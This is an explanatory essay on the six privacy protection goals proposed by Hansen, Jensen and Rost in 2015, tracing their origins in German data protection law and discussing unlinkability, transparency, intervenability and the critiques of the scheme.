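# The six protection goals for privacy engineering of Marit Hansen, Meiko Jensen and Martin Rost

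## The 2015 paper and where its goals came from

*Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (2015), by Marit Hansen, Meiko Jensen and Martin Rost, is an eight-page paper on privacy engineering, the methods engineers use to build privacy requirements into systems and test them. Security engineers have long worked towards three properties of a system: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Hansen, Jensen and Rost add three more to protect the people the data is about, and call all six "protection goals". Unlinkability means that nobody can join personal data from one purpose and context with data from another. Transparency means that people can understand and reconstruct how an organisation processes the data. Intervenability means that they can step in to correct, stop or change the processing.

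The paper fills pages 159 to 166 of the proceedings of the IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops, held in San Jose, California, on 21 and 22 May 2015. Hansen, Jensen and Rost spoke on the first day. In their two-sentence abstract, they say the six goals are meant to provide "a common scheme" for the legal, technical, economic and societal sides of privacy in complex IT systems. They also promise to review the state of practice, existing techniques and remaining research for each goal, though eight pages leave little more than a page for each.

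The paper was roughly what the organisers of the International Workshop on Privacy Engineering had asked for. They wrote in their call for papers that new laws and standards would not by themselves get developers to adopt suitable techniques, and that concrete proposals for methods and tools were "few and in need of immediate attention".

Hansen, Jensen and Rost all worked for the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (ULD), the data protection authority of the north German state of Schleswig-Holstein. The ULD inspects and advises public bodies and companies, but it also did research, which helps explain why its staff were writing for engineers. In *Die Neuen Schutzziele* ("The New Protection Goals"), a talk in Bonn, Rost (2010) said the ULD had 40 staff, seven of them on projects, and listed work on online anonymity and identity management.

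Hansen became the state's data protection commissioner in September 2015, four months after the workshop. In *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert* (2015), the state premier, Albig, introduced her as a computer scientist well versed in law. She still headed the authority when it issued ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), its activity report for 2025. On 30 September 2026 the broadcaster ntv reported in *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026) that Ambrock was to succeed her. Rost led the working group behind the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell*, the German authorities' joint method for advising on and auditing data processing. Jensen moved into academia and appears as a contributor from Kiel University of Applied Science in Castelluccia, D'Acquisto and colleagues' *Data Protection Engineering* and from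 Karlstad University in Pallas, Koerner and colleagues' *Privacy Engineering From Principles to Practice*.

### What a protection goal is

A protection goal is an abstract property that a system should have, such as confidentiality. Engineers work towards it with concrete measures, such as encryption or a lock on the server room. The goal is the reason for choosing a measure and the standard for judging whether it is enough.

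Hansen (2015) described the routine in *Protection Goals for Privacy Auditing and Privacy Engineering*, a talk in Stockholm that October. She took it from a standard of the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. Engineers first record the present state of the system. They then decide whether its need for protection is "normal", "high" or "very high", choose safeguards to match, and compare the target with the actual state to see whether the safeguards are sufficient. They repeat the process because systems change over their lifetime.

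The weight each goal gets depends on the case. Zwingelberg and Hansen (2012), in *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems*, use regional statistics on energy consumption as an example. If nobody can trace the figures to a household, they may not count as personal data, and confidentiality may hardly matter, though integrity and availability do. But some countries forbid sending detailed energy data abroad because a foreign power might infer preparations for war from them. In those countries, the law may require more confidentiality, or less integrity if the statisticians deliberately blur the figures before publishing them.

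Hansen, Jensen and Rost defined the three security goals in their slides for the 2015 workshop. Confidentiality means that unauthorised parties cannot access data or the services that process them. Encryption is the obvious safeguard, since a thief who takes an encrypted laptop cannot read its files. Integrity means that nobody can change data or services without authority or without detection. A digital signature provides only detection. Someone can still alter a signed document, but the altered text will no longer match the signature.

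In the same slides, availability means that people can always get at data and services "in a comprehensible, processable, timely manner". This is stricter than what Zwingelberg and Hansen required in 2012, which was only that systems be available when needed. Backups are a standard safeguard, but under the 2015 definition, restoring one on time would not be enough if nobody could open the restored files.

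All three goals apply when someone loses an electronic identity card. Zwingelberg and Hansen require that the issuer revoke the card within a guaranteed time (availability), that the holder cannot continue using a revoked card (integrity), and that only authorised people learn of the revocation, so the issuer should avoid publishing a list of revoked cards (confidentiality). The goals do not specify a technology, but a designer can use them to identify the questions to answer before choosing one.

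Applying the security routine to privacy is less simple than it looks. Rost pointed out in 2010 that security is concerned first with the organisation, while data protection is concerned with the people whom the organisation's activities affect. The two can conflict, and Rost gave the example of administering a firewall, presumably because doing it well may involve watching a good deal of other people's traffic. The treatment of risk is another difficulty. A company may reduce a risk to its own assets, insure against it, or accept it and budget for the loss. Hansen warned in Stockholm that this way of thinking can be problematic where the possible damage is a violation of somebody's basic right. It is hard to see what authority a company has to accept a risk on its customers' behalf, and Zwingelberg and Hansen had already noted that insurance does not shift legal accountability.

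### The three added goals, 2009 to 2014

Confidentiality, integrity and availability were in use as a set by the early 1980s. Zwingelberg and Hansen describe decades of debate over whether to change or extend the set, but it stayed the same. In 1999 the Common Criteria, a catalogue for certifying the security of computer products, became an international standard. It included a "Privacy Class" with four entries: anonymity, pseudonymity, unlinkability and unobservability. The word "unlinkability" is therefore older than the six protection goals, though it had a narrower meaning in the Common Criteria. The Privacy Class never gained the standing of the three security goals.

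The new attempt began in 2009 with an article by Rost and the computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann, "Datenschutz-Schutzziele – revisited", in the German journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*. Rost's talk of October 2010, which develops the article's scheme further, shows the concerns behind it. Organisations had the upper hand over citizens and customers. The federal data protection act still reflected the 1970s, when data sat on central mainframes that seldom exchanged anything. Hardly anyone checked compliance. Rost quoted an official from North Rhine-Westphalia who had two to two and a half staff to oversee how 700,000 companies and all the public authorities monitored their employees, enough to inspect each company about once every thousand years.

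Rost responded by looking for reference points that organisations could understand, that followed from the law, and that outside inspectors could check largely by machine. Protection goals were the promising candidate. In February 2008, the Federal Constitutional Court had recognised a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, which had just given two of the goals constitutional weight. Rost used that judgment as his starting point.

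German law also already had lists of protection goals. Seven states, including Berlin and North Rhine-Westphalia, shared an identical clause with six entries: confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity, auditability and transparency. It is easy to confuse with the later scheme, which also has six goals. Rost thought the list was badly made. In his view, authenticity was part of integrity, and auditability was another name for transparency. A more serious problem was that such lists gave legislators no basis for deciding when to stop adding goals, such as findability or anonymity. He wanted a small number of elementary goals from which the others would follow. This approach added unlinkability and intervenability and removed the duplicates.

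In *Privacy by Design and the New Protection Goals* (2011), Rost and Kirsten Bock argued for merging the protection goals with Privacy by Design. The article first appeared in German, again in *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*. Privacy by Design is a set of seven principles that Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of Ontario, had promoted and the world's data protection commissioners had endorsed in October 2010. The protection goals had one practical advantage, which was that they fitted the methods of risk analysis and baseline protection that security departments already used.

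By then the goals were being written into a statute. Zwingelberg and Hansen mention "some adoptions" in national or regional data protection law, but the only act they cite is the Landesdatenschutzgesetz (LDSG), the data protection act of Schleswig-Holstein, the ULD's own state. The government's bill, in the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und des Landesverfassungsschutzgesetzes* (2011), is dated 10 August 2011. The amended act came into force at the start of 2012, according to ULD's *Vorstellungen und Erwartungen an die Politik* (2012). Section 5(1), reprinted in ULD's *Datenschutzrecht* (2016), requires public bodies to take technical and organisational measures that secure all six goals, with each goal named in brackets.

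The wording of the three new goals follows Rost's slides of October 2010 almost phrase by phrase. Both texts, for instance, say transparency requires that people can trace, check and assess the processing with reasonable effort. Either the interior ministry worked from the ULD's text or both drew on a common draft. The goals became law, and the bill proposed a fine of up to 50,000 euros for anyone who took no such measures at all. But their enactment is weak evidence that the idea had persuaded outsiders, since the authority that developed the goals was in the same small state as the parliament that enacted them.

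According to the government's explanatory notes, the act's unlinkability goal did not apply to police work to avert dangers and prosecute crimes, because police law and the code of criminal procedure had their own rules on using data for a new purpose. The heading of section 5 still referred only to "data security", although half the goals under it came from outside that field.

Zwingelberg and Hansen's own contribution in 2012 was to apply the scheme to electronic identity cards. They listed what each of the six goals would require at every stage of a card's life, from testing through daily use to replacement. Unlinkability was the most interesting goal. The Swedish and Estonian cards carried the national personal code, which both authorities and companies used, so anyone with two databases could match the people in them by that number. Finland and Denmark had introduced a separate derived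 number, and the German card contained only the card's own serial number. Zwingelberg and Hansen also warned that a designer could satisfy all six goals and still have no legal basis for holding the data.

The last step before San Jose was a December 2014 report for ENISA, the European Union's agency for network and information security. Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014), with Hansen among the seven authors, wanted to narrow the gap between the law and the available technology. The draft of the GDPR, the EU's new data protection law, would require data protection "by design", but it remained unclear how engineers should do this. The report organises its design advice around eight strategies rather than the six goals, but its survey of techniques has separate sections on transparency and intervenability. Of the survey's roughly 25 pages, about three cover transparency and less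 than one covers intervenability.

### What was new in 2015

Very little of the scheme in the 2015 paper was new. Rost's slides of 2010 already had the six names and arranged them in three opposed pairs, and the goals had been in Schleswig-Holstein's law for more than three years. Rost had also attached safeguards to each goal in 2010. He listed redundancy for availability, encryption and the separation of roles for confidentiality, and the comparison of hash values (short fingerprints of a file, taken before and after processing) for integrity.

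The new work was a survey of the goals for IT systems in general, which Hansen, Jensen and Rost presented in English to engineers. Zwingelberg and Hansen had dealt with identity cards. The lists of techniques in the 2015 slides are longer and more technical than Rost's. The list for confidentiality, for example, includes onion routing, which sends a message through a chain of relays so that no single relay knows both sender and recipient, and secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Intervenability, for which the ENISA report had little material, has its own list, ranging from help desks to a stop button for running processes.

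In Stockholm, Hansen told her audience that other approaches to privacy engineering offered little on transparency and intervenability. She said designers needed to apply "all six" goals from the perspective of the individual, not the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data).

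## What unlinkability, transparency and intervenability mean

### Unlinkability

For unlinkability, Hansen and colleagues divide privacy-relevant data into "domains that are constituted by a common purpose and context". A hospital's treatment records are one such domain, and a supermarket's loyalty scheme is another. The hospital may link a patient's blood test to last year's operation because both belong to her treatment, but the supermarket must not be able to link either to her shopping.

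"Privacy-relevant data" covers more than personal data. Danezis and colleagues include anything that could help someone make a link to a person, even a list of timestamps. The 2015 wording, "cannot be linked", is strong. In 2012, Zwingelberg and Hansen also accepted a standard under which linking would take disproportionate effort, which is closer to what engineers can usually achieve.

The definition follows European data protection law, where the legality of using data depends largely on the purpose. Unlinkability combines the legal rules of purpose limitation, which restricts an organisation's reuse of data for other purposes, and data minimisation, which stops it from collecting more data than the purpose needs or keeping it for longer. As techniques, Hansen and colleagues list access control, separate databases, the avoidance of identifiers, and generalisation, which includes replacing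 names with pseudonyms. Covert, Francis and colleagues, in *Towards a Triad for Data Privacy*, quote the paper's judgement that "the most effective method for unlinkability is data avoidance". This is hard to dispute, since data that does not exist cannot be linked.

A shop selling alcohol, for example, needs to know that a customer is over 18, but not her name or date of birth. Some electronic identity cards reveal everything anyway, because they can only send their complete certificate. Zwingelberg and Hansen cited Estonia's card as one of these. They preferred attribute-based credentials, which let the cardholder derive a token that contains only the chosen fact and still carries the issuer's valid signature. The shop can trust the token, and two shops that compare their records can't match them to the same customer. The German card adds a legal check. To read data from it, a service needs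 a certificate, which a government authority issues after checking that the service needs the data for its stated purpose.

Hansen had earlier helped write a stricter definition of unlinkability, which is easy to confuse with this one. It appears in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010), a glossary that they began in 2000 and revised for ten years. A version also circulated as a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. In the glossary, two items are unlinkable if an attacker "cannot sufficiently distinguish whether these IOIs are related or not". IOIs are "items of interest", such as people, messages or actions. "Attacker" is a morally neutral term for anyone who wants to make the link. Hansen told Bialski and Bachmann, in *The terms of anonymity*, that the attacker may be a police force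 acting lawfully.

Suppose 100 people use a network and an attacker sees two messages. Under this definition, the messages are unlinkable if, for the attacker, the probability that one person sent both is close to 1/100. Pfitzmann and Hansen also define an "unlinkability delta", the difference between the unlinkability after the attacker has observed the system and the unlinkability before. The delta is never positive, because they assume that attackers do not forget. A delta of zero means that observing the system did not help the attacker link the messages, but the attacker may already have been able to link them.

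The 2015 definition is looser in one respect. A bank that links all of a customer's payments to her account satisfies it, because the payments share a purpose and context, but those payments are linkable under the glossary's definition. Danezis and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote and say that stricter forms may also support the goal. The looser version is easier to map onto the law, but it specifies no attacker and no probability. It also depends heavily on where the boundary of a domain is drawn, and a company can make one large domain out of several small ones by describing its purpose broadly enough. Covert and colleagues noticed that "domain" could even suggest that data ought to be linkable to similar domains outside the system, though that reading seems forced.

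Calculating the probability that two records describe the same person can show that they are linkable even when they share no identifier. For example, two services in a town of 10,000 people give each customer a separate pseudonym and share no customer number, but both store postcode, birth date and sex. The town has 20 postcodes, and the residents' ages span 70 years, which gives 25,550 possible birth dates and 20 × 25,550 × 2 = 1,022,000 combinations. If the residents are spread evenly across these combinations, the expected number of others who share a given person's combination is 9,999 ÷ 1,022,000, or about 0.01. If both services have a record for every resident, two records picked at random, one from each service, have a 1 in 10,000 chance of describing the same person. If all three fields match, the chance is about 99%.

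People in real towns are less evenly distributed. Students are concentrated in a few postcodes and birth years, the oldest residents are easier to single out, and same-sex twins who live together share all three fields. But the services have clearly failed to keep their records apart, even though each uses a technique on the list. Zwingelberg and Hansen had already warned that name and date of birth are often enough to merge databases, and here the records can be merged without the name.

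Generalisation helps. If both services store only the year of birth, the number of combinations falls to 2,800 and each person shares one with about 3.6 others. If they also drop the postcode, each person shares one with about 71. The glossary sets no threshold for "sufficiently", so it is unclear how many others would be enough. Hansen told Bialski and Bachmann that she and Pfitzmann wrote it for communication networks, where they could assume that the attacker does not read the messages, and "never really addressed database terminology". That assumption fails for databases, because an attacker links records by comparing their contents.

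### Transparency

The transparency goal covers "all" privacy-relevant processing, along with its legal, technical and organisational setting, and applies "at any time". People usually need different material to understand the processing than to reconstruct it. Before the processing starts, someone deciding whether to consent needs to know who wants her data, what for, and what the risks are. Zwingelberg and Hansen call this ex-ante transparency. Ex-post transparency means being able to find out later what happened. This requires a log or some other record, because even an honest privacy policy only describes what the organisation intended to do.

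Who receives the information matters as much as when they receive it. Danezis and colleagues want organisations to fit the amount and form of information to its recipients, whether users, internal auditors or the supervisory authority. For example, someone who loses an identity card needs to know whom to call, while an auditor needs a log of who revoked each card and when. Zwingelberg and Hansen suggest that the log might also record the reason for each revocation.

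In law, transparency covers the duty to tell people how their data is used and their right to see the data on request. It also supports consent, which is invalid unless the person was informed. Controllers need transparency from the contractors who process data for them, and authorities need it from the controllers. Danezis and colleagues doubt that full transparency is possible or desirable, given police investigations and business secrets. The 2015 definition covers "all" processing and makes no exception for either.

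Hansen and colleagues list logs, documentation, privacy policies, status dashboards, breach notifications and services through which people can look up their own data as tools for transparency. Such tools differ in how much trust they require. Danezis and colleagues point out that a user of Google's privacy dashboard has to rely on Google to present the situation fairly. Lightbeam, a Firefox add-on, monitored tracking sites itself and graphed how they interacted. TaintDroid detected where phone apps were sending data. A suspicious user will prefer these independent tools, although they cannot show what a company does with the data on its own servers.

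Hansen and colleagues also give "accountability" as another word for transparency, which blurs a useful distinction. An accountable organisation has to answer for what it does and show that it was lawful. A company could make an illegal sale of customer data transparent by documenting it fully, but somebody would still have to make the company answer for it. Danezis and colleagues more accurately call transparency a prerequisite for accountability.

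The definition of transparency does not settle whose understanding counts. Suppose a 60-page privacy policy correctly names every recipient, purpose and retention period. A lawyer at the supervisory authority could work through it, but customers will not. If the information has to suit its audience, as Danezis and colleagues propose, the policy is transparent to the authority but not to customers, even though it is complete.

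The usual remedy is a layered notice, with a short summary on top and the details underneath. This helps, but the company normally decides what goes in the summary. Software could read the policy instead. Websites could declare their practices in P3P, a format for machine-readable policies, and a program called Privacy Bird compared them with the user's preferences and alerted her with icons or sounds. According to Danezis and colleagues, critics objected that P3P's categories were too coarse and could be interpreted in different ways. Having software read a vague policy does not make the policy clearer. Danezis and colleagues also observe that people tend to be thinking about something else when they are asked for consent, and better drafting will not do much about that.

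### Intervenability

Intervenability means that "intervention is possible concerning all ongoing or planned privacy-relevant data processing". In *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering*, a talk in Hamburg five days after the workshop, Hansen (2015) asked who should be able to intervene, where, when and how. She named data subjects, controllers and supervisory authorities as those who should, but answered "when" only with more questions, "Always?" and "How quickly?"

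The legal duties are easier to specify. Hansen traced them to the right to informational self-determination, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised in 1983, and to the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR later replaced. People may have wrong data corrected and, in certain circumstances, have data erased. Zwingelberg and Hansen stress that erasure must include copies on backup media. Withdrawing consent should prevent further processing but does not make earlier processing unlawful. If a computer has made a decision about someone, she should be able to give her side, and a member of staff should be able to overrule the decision. If all this fails, people can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court.

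Stopping a process is more often the operator's job, since the operator may want to prevent further harm or investigate. Hansen and colleagues therefore list a stop button and system snapshots among their techniques, along with configuration menus and manual override. They also list break-glass procedures, which give staff privileged access in an emergency, for example to a patient's file. Hansen added that the system should log each use and that such access should remain the exception.

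The help desk, the least technical item on the list, also raises design problems. Hansen wanted people to have a single point of contact even when many organisations share the processing. But that contact should not gather everyone's data in one place, and its staff may need to check callers' identities so that a stranger can't have someone else's data corrected or erased.

Liability is sometimes the obstacle to intervenability. Hansen described homes for people who need assistance, fitted with cameras and sensors, some of them in the bed, so that a monitoring service can react if a resident falls and does not get up. For liability reasons, nobody could switch the equipment off, so residents, guests and carers could not avoid being observed. An off switch would be easy to build, but someone would have to accept responsibility for a fall that happened while the cameras were off.

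Intervenability differs from "notice and choice", though the two are easily confused, partly because Hansen and colleagues list "(Notice and) Choice" among other words for intervenability. Under notice and choice, which the US Federal Trade Commission has encouraged since the mid-1990s, a company tells people what it will do with their data, and they decide whether to agree. Hansen thought this had not worked well because the notice often failed to make the processing transparent, the choices were very limited and perhaps too complex, and "take it or leave it" was not usually an appropriate form of intervention. Notice and choice also concentrates on the individual's decision, while intervenability covers what happens when something goes wrong later and gives controllers and authorities a part in fixing it.

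### Making intervenability precise

In Stockholm in October 2015, Hansen gave five reasons why intervenability was not prominent in the research literature, repeating a list from her Hamburg talk. Intervenability is hard to formalise and measure. Researchers had proposed far fewer techniques for it than for data minimisation. It often cannot be achieved within the IT system alone. It needs a running system with clear responsibilities, so a prototype is not enough. There is no fixed solution, because the processes for intervening have to change as the system does.

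The shortage of techniques is more a result of neglect than a cause of it. The other reasons are persuasive, especially the dependence on people and institutions outside the system. A researcher can test an encryption scheme on a laptop, but testing a right to complain requires an organisation that receives complaints and someone with the power to act on them.

There had been at least one attempt at formal notation. *Machine-Readable Privacy Certificates for Services* (2013) proposed certificates that would let people or programs search for services matching their privacy requirements. It writes a privacy property as a protection goal paired with a set of attributes that describe how the service meets it. One example pairs confidentiality with encryption, the DES algorithm, a 112-bit key and the condition "in transit". The scheme also defines intervenability as a goal, but the attributes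 of a measure such as a help desk are less obvious than the algorithm and key length of encryption.

In 2016 Meis and Heisel, in *Understanding the Privacy Goal Intervenability*, tried to break the goal into requirements that software engineers could check. From the international privacy standard ISO/IEC 29100 and the draft GDPR, they extracted 18 requirements for intervenability and seven for the transparency people need to intervene. They used these to build a classification in which data subjects have seven ways to intervene, including withdrawing consent, objecting, and challenging the accuracy of data. Authorities have four, such as ordering erasure or banning the processing. There are eight possible effects, and only certain pairings of intervention and effect are valid. For example, a challenge to accuracy can lead to correction, amendment or erasure, while withdrawal of consent can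 lead to erasure, restricted processing or no processing. An engineer can check whether a system supports each valid pairing.

Meis and Heisel then compared the classification with the literature. Of 298 papers that looked relevant from their titles and abstracts, 33 proved to be so on a full reading, and every concept of intervention in them had a place in the scheme. None of the 33 mentioned that people should hear how their request is progressing, which Meis and Heisel had included because the draft GDPR required an answer within a month. Only one discussed data portability, the right to take a usable copy of one's data elsewhere. (Hansen had guessed in May 2015 that this right was "probably gone" from the draft. It survived into the final GDPR.)

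This is decent evidence that the list is complete, at least measured against a literature that Hansen considered thin, but it doesn't show that engineers who use the list build better systems. The scheme also does little about measurement. Its time attribute records when a person may intervene, whereas Hansen asked how quickly anything happens afterwards. A follow-up, *Computer-Aided Identification and Validation of Intervenability Requirements*, moved towards using software to help generate the requirements for a particular system.

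Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervenability" differently, for temporary changes to an automated process, after which the system takes over again. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking while children walk past, or briefly take the wheel to avoid tree roots. Herrmann grades such interventions by the mental effort they demand and extends them to decisions about individual cases, where a person may reject or change what the AI system proposes. This overlaps with the manual override on the 2015 list. But Herrmann excludes emergency shutdowns, and erasure would not qualify either, because it is meant to be permanent. Herrmann specifies what a user should see and be able to do more exactly than the 2015 definition does, but covers a much smaller part of data protection.

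### Erasure after disclosure

None of these schemes works well for data that has already left the organisation. Suppose a shop passes a customer's address to a credit agency, which combines it with other information to calculate a score and sells the score to a lender. The customer then withdraws her consent and asks the shop to erase everything. The shop erases her data, including the backups, but the lender still turns her down because of the score.

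Hansen presented a chain of this kind in Hamburg as a "difficult problem". A different party may be responsible at each step, each may add to the data, and the person concerned may end up with a higher price, worse credit terms or under suspicion without knowing what led to it. Hansen asked how individuals could intervene. A few months earlier, Danezis and colleagues had conceded that technology does little to control information after someone has passed it on.

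The relevant requirement in Meis and Heisel's list is that the controller erase the data and not disseminate it further, but this doesn't cover copies already sent. Article 19 of the final GDPR also requires the controller to tell every recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to name the recipients if the person asks. The shop can comply only if it recorded where it sent her address, so her ability to intervene depends on those records. She could also keep her own record with the Data Track, a tool from European research projects that logs on the user's side what she has disclosed and to whom, and helps her request correction and erasure. It would show that she gave the shop her address, but it could not by itself reveal the lender, because she never gave the lender her address.

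Even a complete list of recipients does not guarantee erasure. The credit agency may have its own legal basis for keeping the address, and the score is new data that the shop never held. The customer can send a separate request to each recipient in the chain and complain to the supervisory authority if one refuses.

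## Why there are six goals and how they conflict

### The argument for six

The shop, the credit agency and the lender in that example may all have had excellent security. Even if no thief read the customer's file, nobody tampered with it, and the lender could open it at any time, she was still turned down because of a score she had never seen. Cases like hers are the basic reason for adding other goals to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

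Rost, Hansen and their colleagues at the ULD made the case for the additions in pieces over several years. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. The three security goals mainly protect an organisation's own data and services.
2. The organisation may itself be the threat to the people whose data it holds.
3. What the law demands beyond security fits under three further goals: unlinkability, transparency and intervenability.
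4. Engineers and lawyers can then share one method.

The claim about security describes how people usually practise it more than what the word means. Encryption that keeps thieves out of a clinic's server protects the patients at least as much as the clinic. Danezis and colleagues recount that researchers on "multilateral security" have asked designers since 1994 to consider the interests of everyone involved, including users. The GDPR also has a security principle. According to *Integrity and confidentiality*, guidance from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, the assets and risks that matter under this principle are those of the data subjects. The guidance notes that an event with minor consequences for an organisation may interfere severely with somebody's rights, and that the reverse may also happen. If a clinic emails one test result to the wrong address, the mishap is small for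 the clinic, but the patient may lose a job over it.

Designers can use the three security goals on people's behalf. But none of these goals specifies what an authorised organisation may do with the data, and the organisation usually decides who is authorised. *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022), a study of practitioners, observes that legal principles such as consent, purpose limitation and data minimisation have little or no overlap with information security.

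The best supported of the four premises is that the organisation may be the threat. Rost (2018), in the editorial *Schutzziele im Datenschutz* ("Protection Goals in Data Protection"), argues that organisations create risks merely by collecting, processing and passing on personal data. On this view, safeguards should primarily reduce the interference with people's rights, and secondarily secure the computers. Bock (2013), in *Privacy by Design with or without information security?*, calls the motives behind technical systems the biggest problem in data protection.

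If the organisation is the threat, it is odd to rely on it to install the safeguards. Danezis and colleagues acknowledge that many mechanisms for intervention need the service provider's cooperation. They refer to the "honest-but-curious" model, in which the provider follows the agreed procedure but learns whatever it can. A help desk offers little protection against a dishonest provider, so people have to turn to the supervisory authority or the courts.

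### Whether three more goals cover the law

Bock's 2013 slides group the legal duties much as the 2015 paper does, with purpose limitation under unlinkability, duties to inform and document under transparency, and correction, choice and data portability under intervenability. (The slides cite articles of the draft GDPR, but the numbers match the 1995 directive.)

The grouping is sensible but leaves out lawfulness, fairness and accountability, which Danezis and colleagues use as guidance for balancing the six goals. Some duties could also fit under more than one goal. Danezis and colleagues, like Bock, treat data portability as a form of intervention, while PANELFIT links it to availability because it saves people from losing their data when they change provider. Either choice is defensible, so the law does not dictate the grouping.

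Porcedda (2019), in *‘Privacy by Design’ in EU Law*, merged the ENISA report's goals with those of LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats in software designs, and ended up with seven goals instead of six. The extra goal is plausible deniability, which means that a person can deny having done something and nobody can prove otherwise, as a whistleblower may need to. Hansen and colleagues list its opposite, non-repudiation, as another word for integrity. Porcedda thinks non-repudiation threatens people only when they are actively trying to deny something, and that it otherwise helps to hold controllers to account. That seems right for most systems, but none of the six goals obviously covers what the whistleblower needs. The closest is unlinkability between her and the document she leaked.

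Porcedda is mainly concerned with fundamental rights. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights divides "privacy" into two rights, respect for private and family life (Article 7) and protection of personal data (Article 8). Lawmakers may limit both rights but may not violate the "essence" of either. Porcedda breaks each right down into attributes, looks for the essence in them, and matches the results to the protection goals. Porcedda concludes that the goals need to be adjusted and developed further. This matters when designers balance the goals, because they could give every goal some weight and still violate the essence of a right.

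In *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, Pohle (2019) raises the more basic objection that "privacy" and "data protection" are essentially contested concepts, meaning that people will go on disagreeing about what they are. Pohle compares building in "privacy" without saying which kind to promising "democracy by design" without saying whether it is direct or representative. The choice affects the engineering. If privacy is secrecy, the system should prevent processing altogether, but if it is fairness, the system should control how processing happens.

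Pohle complains that engineers redefine such words, often very precisely, and then fail to tell lawyers or the public. For example, research on anonymising statistics considers only outside attackers, while data protection law also treats the organisation holding the data as an attacker. Differential privacy, a technique that usually adds random noise to statistics, protects people from being identified correctly but not from being identified falsely. The GDPR does not make this distinction, and people whom an analyst has wrongly matched to a record have a right to correction.

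Neither Porcedda nor Pohle criticizes the 2015 paper directly. Porcedda's criticism is based on the ENISA report, but it also applies to the paper because the report, which Hansen co-wrote, defines the three added goals in almost the same words. Pohle mentions the paper once, in a long list of means for protecting privacy, without specifically criticizing it. He also wrote an article on protection goals for the 2018 journal issue that Rost introduced in an editorial.

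The best reply to Pohle is that the six goals don't require anyone to settle what privacy is. They describe properties of a system, have published definitions, and take their content from European data protection law. Pohle himself wants legal requirements translated into language that engineers understand, and the goals are an attempt at this. But the reply works only where European law applies, and Rost and Bock meant the goals to be universal. The terminology also has the fault Pohle describes, since Hansen helped write two different definitions of unlinkability. Danezis and colleagues call the debate over concepts "justified" in a footnote but decline to join it.

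A defender of the goals could answer Porcedda that the essence of a right is a limit on what the law may permit, and that designers should settle what is permitted before they start balancing. This is a fair answer, but it means that a designer who has skipped the legal question will get no warning from the goals.

### One method for engineers and lawyers

The hope for a shared method rests partly on Zwingelberg and Hansen's observation that security specialists already work with protection goals and lawyers deal every day with conflicting legal interests. Bock showed how one might standardise the work with 54 reference measures for assessing any processing of personal data, by applying the six goals to three components (data, systems and procedures) at three levels of protection (6 × 3 × 3).

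Bygrave's *Data Protection by Design and by Default* finds that Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires both, is not written clearly for the engineers who build information systems. It is less clear whether the six goals have solved this problem. Hansen and colleagues told the 2015 workshop that protection goals "have proven very useful" to implementers, lawyers, authorities and users, but their slides give no evidence. In 2018 Rost wrote that technical staff usually could not tell a data protection measure from an IT security measure, and saw personal data as at most a special kind of data to secure. The shared vocabulary may even encourage this mistake, because an engineer who knows protection goals from IT security will assume that they work the same way in data protection.

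Some of the legal scholars Porcedda cites doubt that legal rules can be hard-wired into a computer, because applying them takes flexibility. This objection applies less to the six goals than to most schemes, because the goals leave the judgement to people.

### Cavoukian's seven principles

Engineers and lawyers already had something in common in Privacy by Design. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, lists Cavoukian's seven principles. In plain words, they are:

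1. Prevent privacy problems, and don't wait to repair them afterwards.
2. Make the privacy-friendly setting the one users get if they do nothing.
3. Build privacy into the system's design from the start.
4. Serve all legitimate interests together, without trading one off against another.
5. Keep data secure from collection to deletion ("end-to-end security").
6. Let outsiders see how the system works ("visibility and transparency").
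7. Design around the interests of the user.

Rost and Bock compared Privacy by Design with the six goals in 2011 and saw much in common. Both promised proactive data protection and emphasised privacy-enhancing technologies. For practical detail, Privacy by Design relied on the ten principles of the Global Privacy Standard, a separate document that the world's data protection commissioners had agreed on in 2006. The six goals relied on the methods of IT security instead.

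Hansen presented the six goals in Stockholm as a method for putting Cavoukian's principles into practice. Constellation Research complains that the principles offer working designers little that is tangible, and Danezis and colleagues say they describe properties rather than give instructions. "Visibility and transparency" and "end-to-end security" have clear counterparts among the six goals. No goal covers the advice to be proactive and to embed privacy in the design, because that advice concerns when to do the work.

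The two schemes disagree most about trade-offs. Cavoukian, whose text 1Kosmos reproduces in *The 7 Foundational Principles of Privacy by Design*, rejects "false dichotomies" such as privacy versus security and says it is possible to have both. Rost and Hansen arranged their goals in pairs because they expected conflict. Zwingelberg and Hansen take a position in between. They expect that when the law strengthens one goal for a particular use, others will probably matter less, but they say this is not a zero-sum game. A good technique can help with two goals at once, as when an identity card proves that its holder is over 18 without giving her name, but such techniques will not resolve every conflict.

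### The three pairs

Hansen and colleagues draw the goals as a six-pointed star, with the members of each pair at opposite points. Their slides describe each pair by its extremes:

| Pair | Extreme of the first goal | Extreme of the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and availability | No access to data or services; authorised parties only | Full access for everybody |
| Integrity and intervenability | No changes to data or process; the organisation decides | All types of changes; the individual decides |
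| Unlinkability and transparency | No linkable data and no disclosure of the process; "need-to-know" | Full linkability and full disclosure; "want-to-know" |

Designers have to balance the goals, because nobody would want a system at either extreme. A record that nobody can open, for example, is perfectly confidential but useless. In *Schutzziele als Optimierungsgebote*, Robrahn and Bock (2018) use a term from legal theory and call the goals "optimisation requirements". Such a requirement has to be met as far as the law and the facts allow, and competing requirements are among its limits, whereas a rule such as a speed limit is either obeyed or broken.

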